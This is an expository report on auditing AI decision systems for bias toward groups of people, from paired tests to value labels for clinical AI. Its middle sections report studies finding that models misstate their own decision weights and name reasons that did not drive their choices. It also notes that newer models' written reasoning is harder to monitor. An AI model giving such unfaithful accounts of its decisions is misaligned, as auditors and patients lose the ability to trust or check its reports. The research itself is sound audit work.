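Auditors who rely on real records struggle to test small groups because they have too few cases. In one group of veterans, for example, there were too few suicides to show whether a model underrated their risk. In a paired test, the auditor can rewrite every file to describe a member of a rare group, so the test can include as many files for that group as for a common one. Paired tests are still difficult when there are many groups to compare and each comparison needs many files.

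A rough formula for the number of files is

n = d × (z₁ + z₂)² / g²

Here g is the smallest gap worth finding and d is the share of files whose decision flips. For a single test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and stricter levels require a larger z₁. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g. The figures below, which Arcuschin and colleagues published for a flip rate of 20%, fit the formula.

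| Files | Smallest detectable gap, one trait tested | Smallest detectable gap, 50 traits tested |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

Finding a gap half as large takes four times as many files, but the number of files grows much more slowly than the number of groups compared. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) made 12 versions of each emergency triage case by combining two sexes with six racial categories. Adding four age bands and two places of residence would give 96 versions, or 95 comparisons with a reference patient. To find a 4-point gap at a flip rate of 20%, an auditor would need about 1,000 files for a single comparison and about 2,300 for all 95 with the Bonferroni correction. But the model would have to make about 220,000 decisions, one for each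 version of each file.

An auditor can reduce this by testing in stages, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and dropping groups that show no sign of a gap. The auditor can also use half the files to find the group that does worst, then test only that group on the other half. The second test is needed because the worst of 95 results will look bad partly by chance.

It is harder to test whether belonging to two groups has an effect beyond the two separate effects. Suppose the clinic's auditor wants to test this for elderly villagers. Each file then needs four versions, one for each combination of age (younger or older) and home (town or village). The auditor calculates the gap between villagers and townspeople among older patients, then subtracts the same gap among younger patients. Both gaps are noisy, so detecting the extra effect takes roughly twice as many files as detecting a single gap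 of the same size. If the extra effect is half as large as the separate ones, detecting it takes about eight times as many files as detecting one of them.

Wang and colleagues found no significant interactions between gender, race and disability, so the separate effects added up. They estimated that models would select a Black disabled woman about 14% more often than an equally qualified White man without a disability. Her disability still lowered her chances of selection, which an audit comparing only these two people would miss.

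Arcuschin and colleagues changed one trait at a time, so their search could miss a penalty that applies only to people with a particular combination of traits. Testing every pair of 50 traits would take 1,225 comparisons instead of 50.

### Medical recommendations for the same symptoms

Medicine has some of the largest paired tests. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

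The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental-health evaluations more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models made mental-health recommendations six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. Special instructions reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

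A later test used OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports the tool's recommendations for 100 emergency cases with 20 patient labels. Triage, tests and treatment were consistent between groups, but mental-health screening was not. OpenEvidence recommended screening in 9% of responses for unlabeled patients, 22% to 24% for transgender patients and 78% to 87% for homeless patients. For Black transgender women the rate was 47%, about twice the rate for transgender patients generally, a difference that separate tests of race and gender identity could easily have missed.

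The evidence on pain treatment conflicts. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* reports 3.4 million responses from ten models to 1,000 cases. Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients often received more or stronger opioid recommendations. Low-income and unemployed patients received fewer opioid recommendations, although the models rated their risk as higher.

In November 2026, Young and Matthews found almost no effect when they varied a patient's race and sex in tests of 17 models under 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and every difference in rated pain was within one point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

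These results conflict less than they appear to. Young and Matthews did not vary housing, income or sexuality, and they tested different models with different prompts. Their sample of only 56 cases was enough to rule out large differences in pain ratings, but in their first experiment they could not rule out a gap of about 20 points in opioid decisions. They could have missed gaps of 3 or 4 points, like those in the hiring and loan tests.

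### What a paired test can miss

The result of a paired test depends on how the file reveals the detail. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how often models correctly identified a user as Black. GPT-5.2 did in 99.3% of cases when the text stated the user's race, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% when a name was the only clue. A test that changes only names may therefore find no bias because the model didn't infer race from them.

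Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, saw a similar pattern in a study with the Dutch employment and social security agency. Describing an applicant as African-American instead of European-American raised the odds of a "yes" from GPT-4o by about 50% in Dutch, whereas using a name typical of the group raised them by about 5%. The auditor should use whichever clue the real files contain. If the clue is a name, the test needs several names per group, since a single name can also suggest an age or social class.

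Artificial files can contain odd combinations, and a model may react to these rather than to the trait being tested. Loan applications in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues paired the name Miguel Garcia with Hinduism, and a janitor's job with an income of $156,564. Small edits can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to group membership. When the researchers rewrote résumés for Gemma 3 12B three times, making the applicant Black instead of White raised acceptance by 2.0 to 2.3 points, while adding a more professional email address raised it by 1.2 to 2.7 points. An auditor should include a few trivial edits to see how large a gap they produce.

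A system can also pass the test while giving one group less weight. The care-management software would have passed because it had no input for race. Its bias came from differences between the real records of Black and White patients, which the test removes by holding everything except race constant.

A gap does not prove that a system is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues treat their findings as candidates for further investigation, since a factor can be legitimate even if the model never cites it. Homeless patients may well need mental-health screening more often, but only a very large difference in need would justify a rate of 78% to 87%, compared with 9% for unlabelled patients. In lending, an auditor would need to know whether borrowers of different religions repay at different rates. Invented applicants never repay or default, so the auditor would have to get that evidence from the lender's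 records.

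## Asking the system to state its own weights

A paired test takes hundreds or thousands of decisions, and a patient or borrower has no way to run one. Language models seem to offer an easier option, because anyone can ask one for a self-report, which is the system's own statement of what it weighed and how much. If self-reports were accurate, the heart clinic could ask its model how much a villager's heart attack counts relative to a townsperson's, and disclose the answer to patients.

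To check a self-report, researchers estimate the weights from a model's choices and compare them with the weights the model reports in a separate conversation, where it cannot see those choices. This test differs from reading the reasoning a model writes alongside a decision. The search for unmentioned factors showed that such reasoning can leave out details that change the outcome, but a model might still report those details correctly if asked.

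### Preferences that researchers planted

A model can describe its own weights correctly just by guessing. Most people like high ceilings, so a model's statement that ceiling height affects its choice of flat will often be right, even if the model has no information about its own workings. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training random preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

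The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each of whom always made the same kind of choice. One, named Macbeth, chose between flats. The two options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper and never showed them the weights. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights it was using. These correlated with the shoppers' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

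When the researchers asked the trained models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models actually used. The original models, which had not been trained on the shoppers' choices, gave answers with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights. Common sense alone therefore can't explain the match between the trained models' answers and their new preferences.

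The researchers then trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the shoppers. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers also tried 100 new shoppers with no planted preferences, for whom the models had to rely on their own idea of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The training raised the correlations for these native preferences from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful to an auditor, who will usually be dealing with native preferences, although common sense can help a model guess them. The best figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

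Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves large errors. Suppose the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100. Someone who ignores the reports and always guesses zero will typically be off by about 58 points. Making the best possible use of the reports reduces the typical error to 50 points if they correlate with the true weights at 0.5, and to 38 points at 0.75. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

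### Stated and fitted error costs

Medical decisions allow a stricter test, because if a model states how much worse one kind of error is than another, that ratio predicts what the model should do with each patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* on four diagnostic tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of the disease and separately asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

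As in the threshold rule, let p be the probability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. D is the cost of deferring. The expected costs are

- (1 − p) × F for diagnosing the disease
- p × M for ruling it out
- D for deferring

A perfectly consistent model would always choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Real models are less consistent, so the fit assumes that the chance of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). As in the PROGRESA study, a computer then finds the values (here F, M and D) that make the actual decisions most probable. Only the ratios between these values are meaningful, and M / F is the error cost ratio.

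Suppose a model's stated weights make a missed case as bad as 20 false alarms and a deferral half as bad as one false alarm. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 0.9 for diagnosing, 2 for ruling out disease and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If its decisions instead fit a ratio of 3 false alarms to one missed case, the expected harm of ruling out disease is only 0.3, which makes it the best choice. A model that keeps ruling out disease in patients like this one is not following its stated weights.

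The table shows how often each set of costs implied the action the model took. For the last column, the researchers added the patient's true probability to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for the specific case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 90% |
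| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 99% |

The self-reports of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three available actions at random. All four models' self-reports tended to overstate the error cost ratio, giving missed diagnoses more weight than the models' decisions implied.

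The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. In some tasks a model deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero easily reproduces that behaviour. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, because its reports did almost as well as the fitted costs. Its main problem was that no fixed set of costs explained its decisions well, so even an accurate report would have been a poor guide to them.

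The method also depends on the probabilities that the models state. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors averaging about 10% moved the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%. Consistent errors would distort it more. If a model's threshold for acting is a stated risk of 10%, but it acts as if that risk were 20%, it appears to treat one missed case as being as bad as 9 false alarms when the real figure is 4. An auditor who fitted separate costs for villagers and townspeople would need to check that the model's stated risks were equally reliable for both groups. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a misjudged risk for an unequal weight.

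### Telling a model which costs to use

If a model cannot describe its costs accurately, a hospital might prefer to set them itself. Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt and fitted the decisions again. The implied ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but often by the wrong amount. The researchers measured this movement on a logarithmic scale, so a model that starts at a ratio of 4 and is told to use 16 is halfway there at 8. Anything between about 12 and 21 would count as on target.

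GPT-5 with high reasoning hit the target ratio most often. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was most likely to fall short, and Llama 4 Scout was most likely to overshoot. Ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and a larger share for DeepSeek R1. A clinic that instructs its model to count villagers and townspeople equally should therefore measure the result rather than assume the instruction worked.

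Prompts can also change weights that nobody meant to change. The researchers supplied the true probability of disease to correct the models' estimates, but the models also began to act as if deferring carried a larger penalty. A self-report that was accurate before such a change could be wrong afterwards.

### Naming the factor that mattered most

Patients and applicants may care less about exact weights than about the main reason for a decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The models chose one option from each pair and named the attribute that mattered most.

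The researchers fitted a regression to the choices on 400 problems for each topic. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its coefficient times the difference between the two options on that attribute. The researchers treated the attribute that contributed most in favour of the predicted option as the inferred driver. On 100 new problems per topic, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% to 85% across individual models and topics.

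Some of these mismatches are harmless, because if efficacy and safety contributed almost equally, either is a fair answer. Models disagreed with the regression 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two factors' contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The regression is also an estimate, so some mismatches could be its error rather than the model's.

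Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one the regression identified, and removed one attribute at a time to see which better explained the model's choice. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. So the named attribute often had some influence, but usually less than the one the regression identified.

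The researchers also had the same model score, in a fresh conversation, how decisive each attribute was. These scores were more consistent across repeated trials than the direct answers, but they matched the inferred driver at almost the same rate, 61.3%. An auditor therefore can't take the consistency of a self-report as evidence that it is accurate.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got better results by training the model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the hint changed the answer of a small model, Qwen3-8B, about half the time. They then asked Qwen whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases and got the whole explanation right in 8.9%. After training on correct explanations, it got 83.4% right.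 A Llama model of similar size, trained to explain Qwen's answers, got only 58.1% right, so Qwen probably had some access to its own workings that another model lacked.

A retrained copy of the model produced the explanations of the original. A hospital using this method would have to keep both versions and train a new explainer whenever the original changed. Li and colleagues warn that anyone using such explanations in high-stakes settings must always validate them with more rigorous methods.

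### What the model would have decided without knowing

A rejected applicant might ask whether the decision would have been the same if the system had not been given their race, which is a simpler question than how much race counted. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can answer this question. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters, each in eight versions covering two genders and four racial groups. A ninth version left out race and gender and called the person "they". Researchers can give a model this version in a fresh conversation to see what it decides without that information.

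The table shows the distance between each model's answers and its answers to the blinded version, measured as the difference in the natural logarithm of the odds of a "yes". A distance of 0.69 means the odds doubled or halved.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide after reading a version without race and gender | 3.81 | 7.25 |
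| Estimate the decision you would have made without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Asking a model what it would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender gave the worst results. Its answers were further from its actual blinded decisions than when it wasn't asked to set race and gender aside. Much of this difference arose because the instructions changed how readily the models said "yes" to anybody, rather than from bias for or against a group. The instructions reduced the average gaps between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under the three that simply told them to ignore, disregard or imagine away the information. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but favoured women when it tried to estimate its blinded decision.

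The models did much better with a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of themselves. They mostly accepted the copy's answer, although they occasionally overrode it in separate tests about siding with the user. But they used the tool too rarely for it to be reliable. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in most of its supposedly blinded questions. An institution that wants a reliable answer should have separate software remove race and gender details and query the copy every time.

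The result is essentially a paired test on a single applicant, and like other paired tests, it does not detect group differences that remain in the rest of the file.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors with access to a model's internals can look there for evidence that doesn't appear in its self-reports or decisions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in them that corresponds to a concept. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that tracked a user's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences typical of experts and, separately, for sentences typical of beginners, then subtracted one average from the other. A new prompt's expertise score is how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

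They applied this to three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, by adding a detail such as "I'm a woman" to questions from 20 occupations. The scores were generally sensible, with adults scoring higher than children and people in a relevant job scoring higher than people in an unrelated one. But they also varied with details that should not matter. Gemma 2 2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The researchers also used the reading level of the models' answers as a sign of how expert the model took the user to be. Reading level changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender.

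The evidence on race and gender is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The paper treats these internal differences as bias, but the caption of its main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race.

A hiring test gave a similar contrast. The models judged 111 résumés for an IT job under names that suggested different races and genders. Their internal scores differed between groups, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. Artificially pushing the activations of Gemma 2 2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. This shows that the internal direction can affect decisions, but not whether the much smaller natural differences between groups do.

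The test of behaviour could also have missed a real gap. By the sample-size formula for paired tests, 111 files are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 12 percentage points if a fifth of the decisions flip. The test would probably have missed gaps of 3 to 5 points, like those in the larger hiring tests. Some of the bias that Fuentes and Mueller describe as hidden may have been too small for their test to detect.

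A direction like this reveals only the concept researchers set out to find. Newer tools turn activations into ordinary text, which could alert an auditor to something nobody had thought to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information. In tests on Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context.

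An auditor could use this to learn that a model has inferred an applicant's gender from a list of hobbies, but would still need a paired test to show that gender changed the decision. The descriptions may also be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The researchers confirmed their main findings with independent methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that noise from some positions in the text corrupted its results. Their revised version discards the noisiest material and filters out spurious words, and it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They describe the work as preliminary.

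In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

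### From flats and drugs to groups of people

Most of the evidence on self-reports does not concern groups of people. Plunkett and colleagues studied preferences about products, and Yamin and colleagues studied the costs of diagnostic errors. The other tests of stated reasons used attributes of drugs, policies and software, or hints in exam questions. Christian and Mazor varied race and gender, and Fuentes and Mueller also varied income, but neither pair asked a model to state a numerical weight for a group. None of these experiments compares a stated group weight with a measured one.

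Models probably also misreport the weights they give to groups of people. They report their weights poorly even for a feature like high ceilings, where there is no obvious reason for concealment. Questions about race or nationality are harder, because developers train models to avoid offensive answers. Models already answer that they do not rank the lives of different nationalities, even when their choices reveal a consistent ranking.

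Group effects also tend to be small. A detail that changes approval rates by 3 to 5 points will seldom be the largest influence on a decision, so a model could correctly name the main reason every time without mentioning that detail. A self-report that is typically off by 38 points on a scale from −100 to 100 also cannot distinguish a small penalty from none.

There is less reason to expect the successes to carry over. Plunkett and colleagues found that training a model to report its preferences improved its answers even about preferences that nobody had planted, but they tested only choices between options with a few measurable attributes. To train a model to report group weights, a developer would first have to measure many of those weights to provide correct examples. If the correct answer in most examples were "equal", the model could score well by always answering "equal", and would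 then miss the groups it weighs unequally, which an auditor most needs to find.

### Accepting or rejecting a self-report

The evidence supports treating a self-report as a claim to test. The following procedure assumes the clinic's auditor can run the model as often as needed.

1. **Get a specific answer.** Ask for a number, such as how much preventing a villager's heart attack counts relative to a townsperson's, for the task the model will perform and with its real instructions. "I treat everyone fairly" is too vague to test. Repeat the question in fresh conversations and record every answer before measuring anything. If the answers vary widely, reject the report.
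2. **Ask another model to guess.** Give a different model the same task description and have it predict the first model's weights. If it does just as well, the self-report may reflect common sense or published audits of similar models. It could still be correct, but it deserves no extra trust as inside knowledge.
3. **Measure the weight from decisions.** Run paired tests that also vary the stated risk, and find the risks at which villagers and townspeople have the same chance of a place. Check that the model's risk estimates are equally accurate for both groups and that a false alarm does equal harm.
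4. **Compare the two using a tolerance set in advance.** Accept the reported number only if the whole 95% interval for the measured weight lies within the tolerance. If the whole interval lies outside, reject it. If the interval straddles the limit, test more files.
5. **Predict new decisions.** Use the reported weight to predict decisions that played no part in the measurement, and do the same with the measured weight. Reject the report if it does clearly worse. If both do badly, the model has no stable weight to report.
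6. **Follow up internal evidence.** If a tool finds a group difference in the activations, run a larger paired test for that group. Do not accept or reject a report on internal evidence alone.

As an invented example of the fourth step, suppose the clinic's model reports a weight of 1.0 for villagers and the auditor has set a tolerance of plus or minus 0.1.

| Measured weight (95% interval) | Decision on the reported weight of 1.0 |
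|---|---|
| 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03) | Accept, if it passes the other steps |
| 0.92 (0.80 to 1.06) | Undecided, test more files |
| 0.68 (0.60 to 0.77) | Reject |

The middle result does not differ significantly from the self-report, because its interval includes 1.0. But the interval also includes a weight of 0.80, so the result doesn't confirm the self-report.

Passing the test supports the model's stated weights only for the groups, task, instructions and model version that the auditor tested. If the model's report about villagers passes, its report about elderly or disabled patients may still be wrong, though it may suggest where to test next. The auditor should repeat the procedure after any change to the model or its prompt, even one as small as adding a risk estimate to each patient's file.

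## Telling users what the system favours

A measured weight is of little use to a doctor who never hears about it. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, propose a value label, which is a short document supplied with a system that states which values and groups its recommendations favour. Their version is for medical AI and concentrates on values. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

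*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, a kind of label for medical software, with an example for software that predicts sepsis. The sheet covers the model's version, how it calculates risk, how well it performs, and when to use it and when not to, but it has no section on what the model favours.

### What developers declare and what test cases measure

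Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. Software shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. Software tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation but would have no way to tell from the screen whose finances had influenced it.

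In the part of the label that deals with such cases, the developer would declare any viewpoint it built in on purpose, such as training the software to recommend more procedures. This part can cover only deliberate choices that the developer is willing to admit. Developers cannot declare a weight they have never noticed, such as one that came from a badly chosen proxy.

Standard test cases would supply the rest. In one, a young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements and her food intake has not increased in the past 24 hours, although her weight is stable. The doctors must decide whether to insert a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% prioritised her autonomy and 53% prioritised preventing imminent harm. Answers from fourteen language models also differed. Some supported forcing the tube, others supported deferring to her or waiting,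 and some mentioned legal liability.

Goldberg and colleagues want a large library of such cases, with answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others for comparison. A label could then show that a model usually sides with most insurers and against most patients. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes Kohane's Human Values Project, which aims to compare models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities. Testers would have to keep replacing the cases, because widely used tests tend to end up in developers' training data.

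### Recovering priorities from 50 dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents VALUEPRISM, a test that could supply the measured part. Kohane and Balicer also worked on this paper. The test has 50 cases, each with two options that a doctor could defend. A language model drafted the cases from published ones, and doctors rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

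Each option has a tag for each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), benefit, avoiding harm, and justice (sharing resources and risks fairly). An option can promote a principle, violate it or do neither. In one case, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Holding the patient promotes benefit and avoiding harm but violates autonomy and justice.

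Twelve models answered every case ten times in January 2026, and 25 American doctors answered each case once. None of them saw the tags. The researchers then scored each tag as +1 for promoting a principle, 0 for neutral and −1 for violating it, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is the proportion of answers in favour of the first option, each d is the first option's score on a principle minus the second's, and each w is the weight on that principle.

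Suppose a feeding tube promotes benefit and violates autonomy, while waiting promotes autonomy and is otherwise neutral. Then d is 1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. With weights of 0.5 on benefit and 0.3 on autonomy, the right-hand side is −0.1, which means choosing the tube about 48% of the time. If the weight on autonomy were only 0.1, that share would rise to about 57%.

Finally, the researchers turned the four weights into shares that add up to 100%. Each share is proportional to exp(w / 0.262), the scaling that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The table gives the shares for the pooled doctors and some of the models. The researchers added GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, in July. The last column shows how often, based on the shares, each is predicted to side with the patient's wishes when one option promotes autonomy but violates benefit and the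 other does the opposite.

| | Autonomy | Benefit | Avoiding harm | Justice | Sides with autonomy over benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 48% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 69% | 13% | 6% | 29% |

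The shares exaggerate differences in behaviour. GPT-5.2's share for benefit is eleven times its share for autonomy, but the formula predicts that it would favour the patient's wishes in about one in five cases where the two conflict. DeepSeek Chat has a much lower autonomy share than the doctors but would favour autonomy over benefit slightly more often than they would, because its large share for justice leaves less for everything else. A label reading "autonomy 6%" would probably make readers think that the model ignores patients. "Follows the patient's wishes in about 2 of 10 clashes with medical benefit" would be easier to understand and to check.

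Eight of the twelve models were within the range of the individual doctors, meaning that their profiles were no further from the pooled profile than those of 95% of the doctors. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro fell outside it, and all four had autonomy shares of 13% or less. The same four fell outside the range under a second statistical method, but four others also had a better than 85% chance of being outside it. The doctors were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so they only roughly represent American doctors and can't be used as a standard for patients.

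### Consistent models and divided doctors

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the doctors' votes. But a typical model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time in about 80% of the cases, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided doctors than on the others. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the options 99% of the time.

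A patient who asks the same model twice about a close case will usually hear the same recommendation, even when two doctors would have a fair chance of disagreeing. This consistency has advantages, since few patients would want advice that changed each time they asked, and the models' written answers tended to mention considerations on both sides. A label could warn in general that the model usually gives one recommendation where doctors are divided, but it would be more useful to show the doctors' split next to the recommendation when a similar test case exists.

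The tags are a weaker part of the method. Eight doctors tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, and 17% were about whether it promoted or violated the principle. These doctors had helped build or approve the cases, so outsiders might agree less.

This disagreement affects what a label can safely include. When the researchers refitted the weights using the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only 2 kept all four principles in the same order. The ranking of models by how far their priorities were from the doctors' was much more stable. So there is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2's priorities were further from the doctors' than Gemini 3 Pro's, but weaker evidence for any one model's exact ranking of the four principles.

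Labels also go out of date when a hospital upgrades its model. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. Its autonomy share was about twice GPT-5.2's, and its justice share was less than half.

### When the patient states a preference

A model's default priorities would matter less if it adjusted to each patient. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether four models do this, using one cancer case and one heart case. Each case appeared once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, such as a wish for quality of life over length of life or a willingness to take risks. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

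| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changed in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

Every response to a patient's statement acknowledged the patient's values, even when the rating did not change as expected. A doctor who reads "given your preference for fewer side effects" should therefore not assume that the preference changed the advice.

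Basu describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible, but the paper's own index puts them at 13% to 27%. Even the larger figures don't prove that the models responded too little, because some preferences should not change the treatment much. The study is also very small. GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case, but with only one case of each kind, the difference could be due to the specialty or the patient.

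Basu also tested six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using the heart case. One made the model disclose its default values before and after reading the patient's preference. With this prompt, the model's responses shifted in the expected direction for five of eight preferences (62.5%), up from four (50%), a difference that could easily be chance.

### Adding group weights to the label

A model's priorities among principles don't show how it weighs different groups of people. A model that gives autonomy a share of 44% might nearly always respect refusals from townspeople but respect refusals from villagers much less often, and its overall profile would not show the difference. A high share for justice means that the model tends to choose options that doctors have tagged as fair, but it could do that and still underestimate how much villagers stand to gain.

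A tester could run the VALUEPRISM cases as paired tests, changing only where the patient lives. But if a fifth of the decisions flipped, a test with 50 cases would reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more, according to the sample-size formula for paired tests. A label therefore needs separate measurements for groups, from larger paired tests or from exchange rates.

Here is a specimen for the heart clinic's referral software. **Every entry is invented.**

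| Value label | Referral adviser, version 2.3, tested September 2026 for ranking referrals only |
|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | Instructed to count all patients equally. No target for the number of procedures. |
| Patient's wishes against medical benefit | Follows the patient's wishes in 4 of 10 test cases. The clinic's doctors do so in 5 of 10 and surveyed patients in 7 of 10. |
| Response to a stated preference | Moves in the patient's direction in 6 of 10 cases |
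| Villagers | A missed heart attack counts 0.68 times as much as a townsperson's (95% interval 0.60 to 0.77) |
| Patients over 75 | A missed heart attack counts 0.97 times as much as a younger patient's (0.88 to 1.07) |
| Explanations that match the software's decision | 95% for townspeople, 75% for villagers |
| Not tested | Disabled patients, patients who need an interpreter |
| What staff should do | Review by hand every villager with a stated risk between 10% and 14% |

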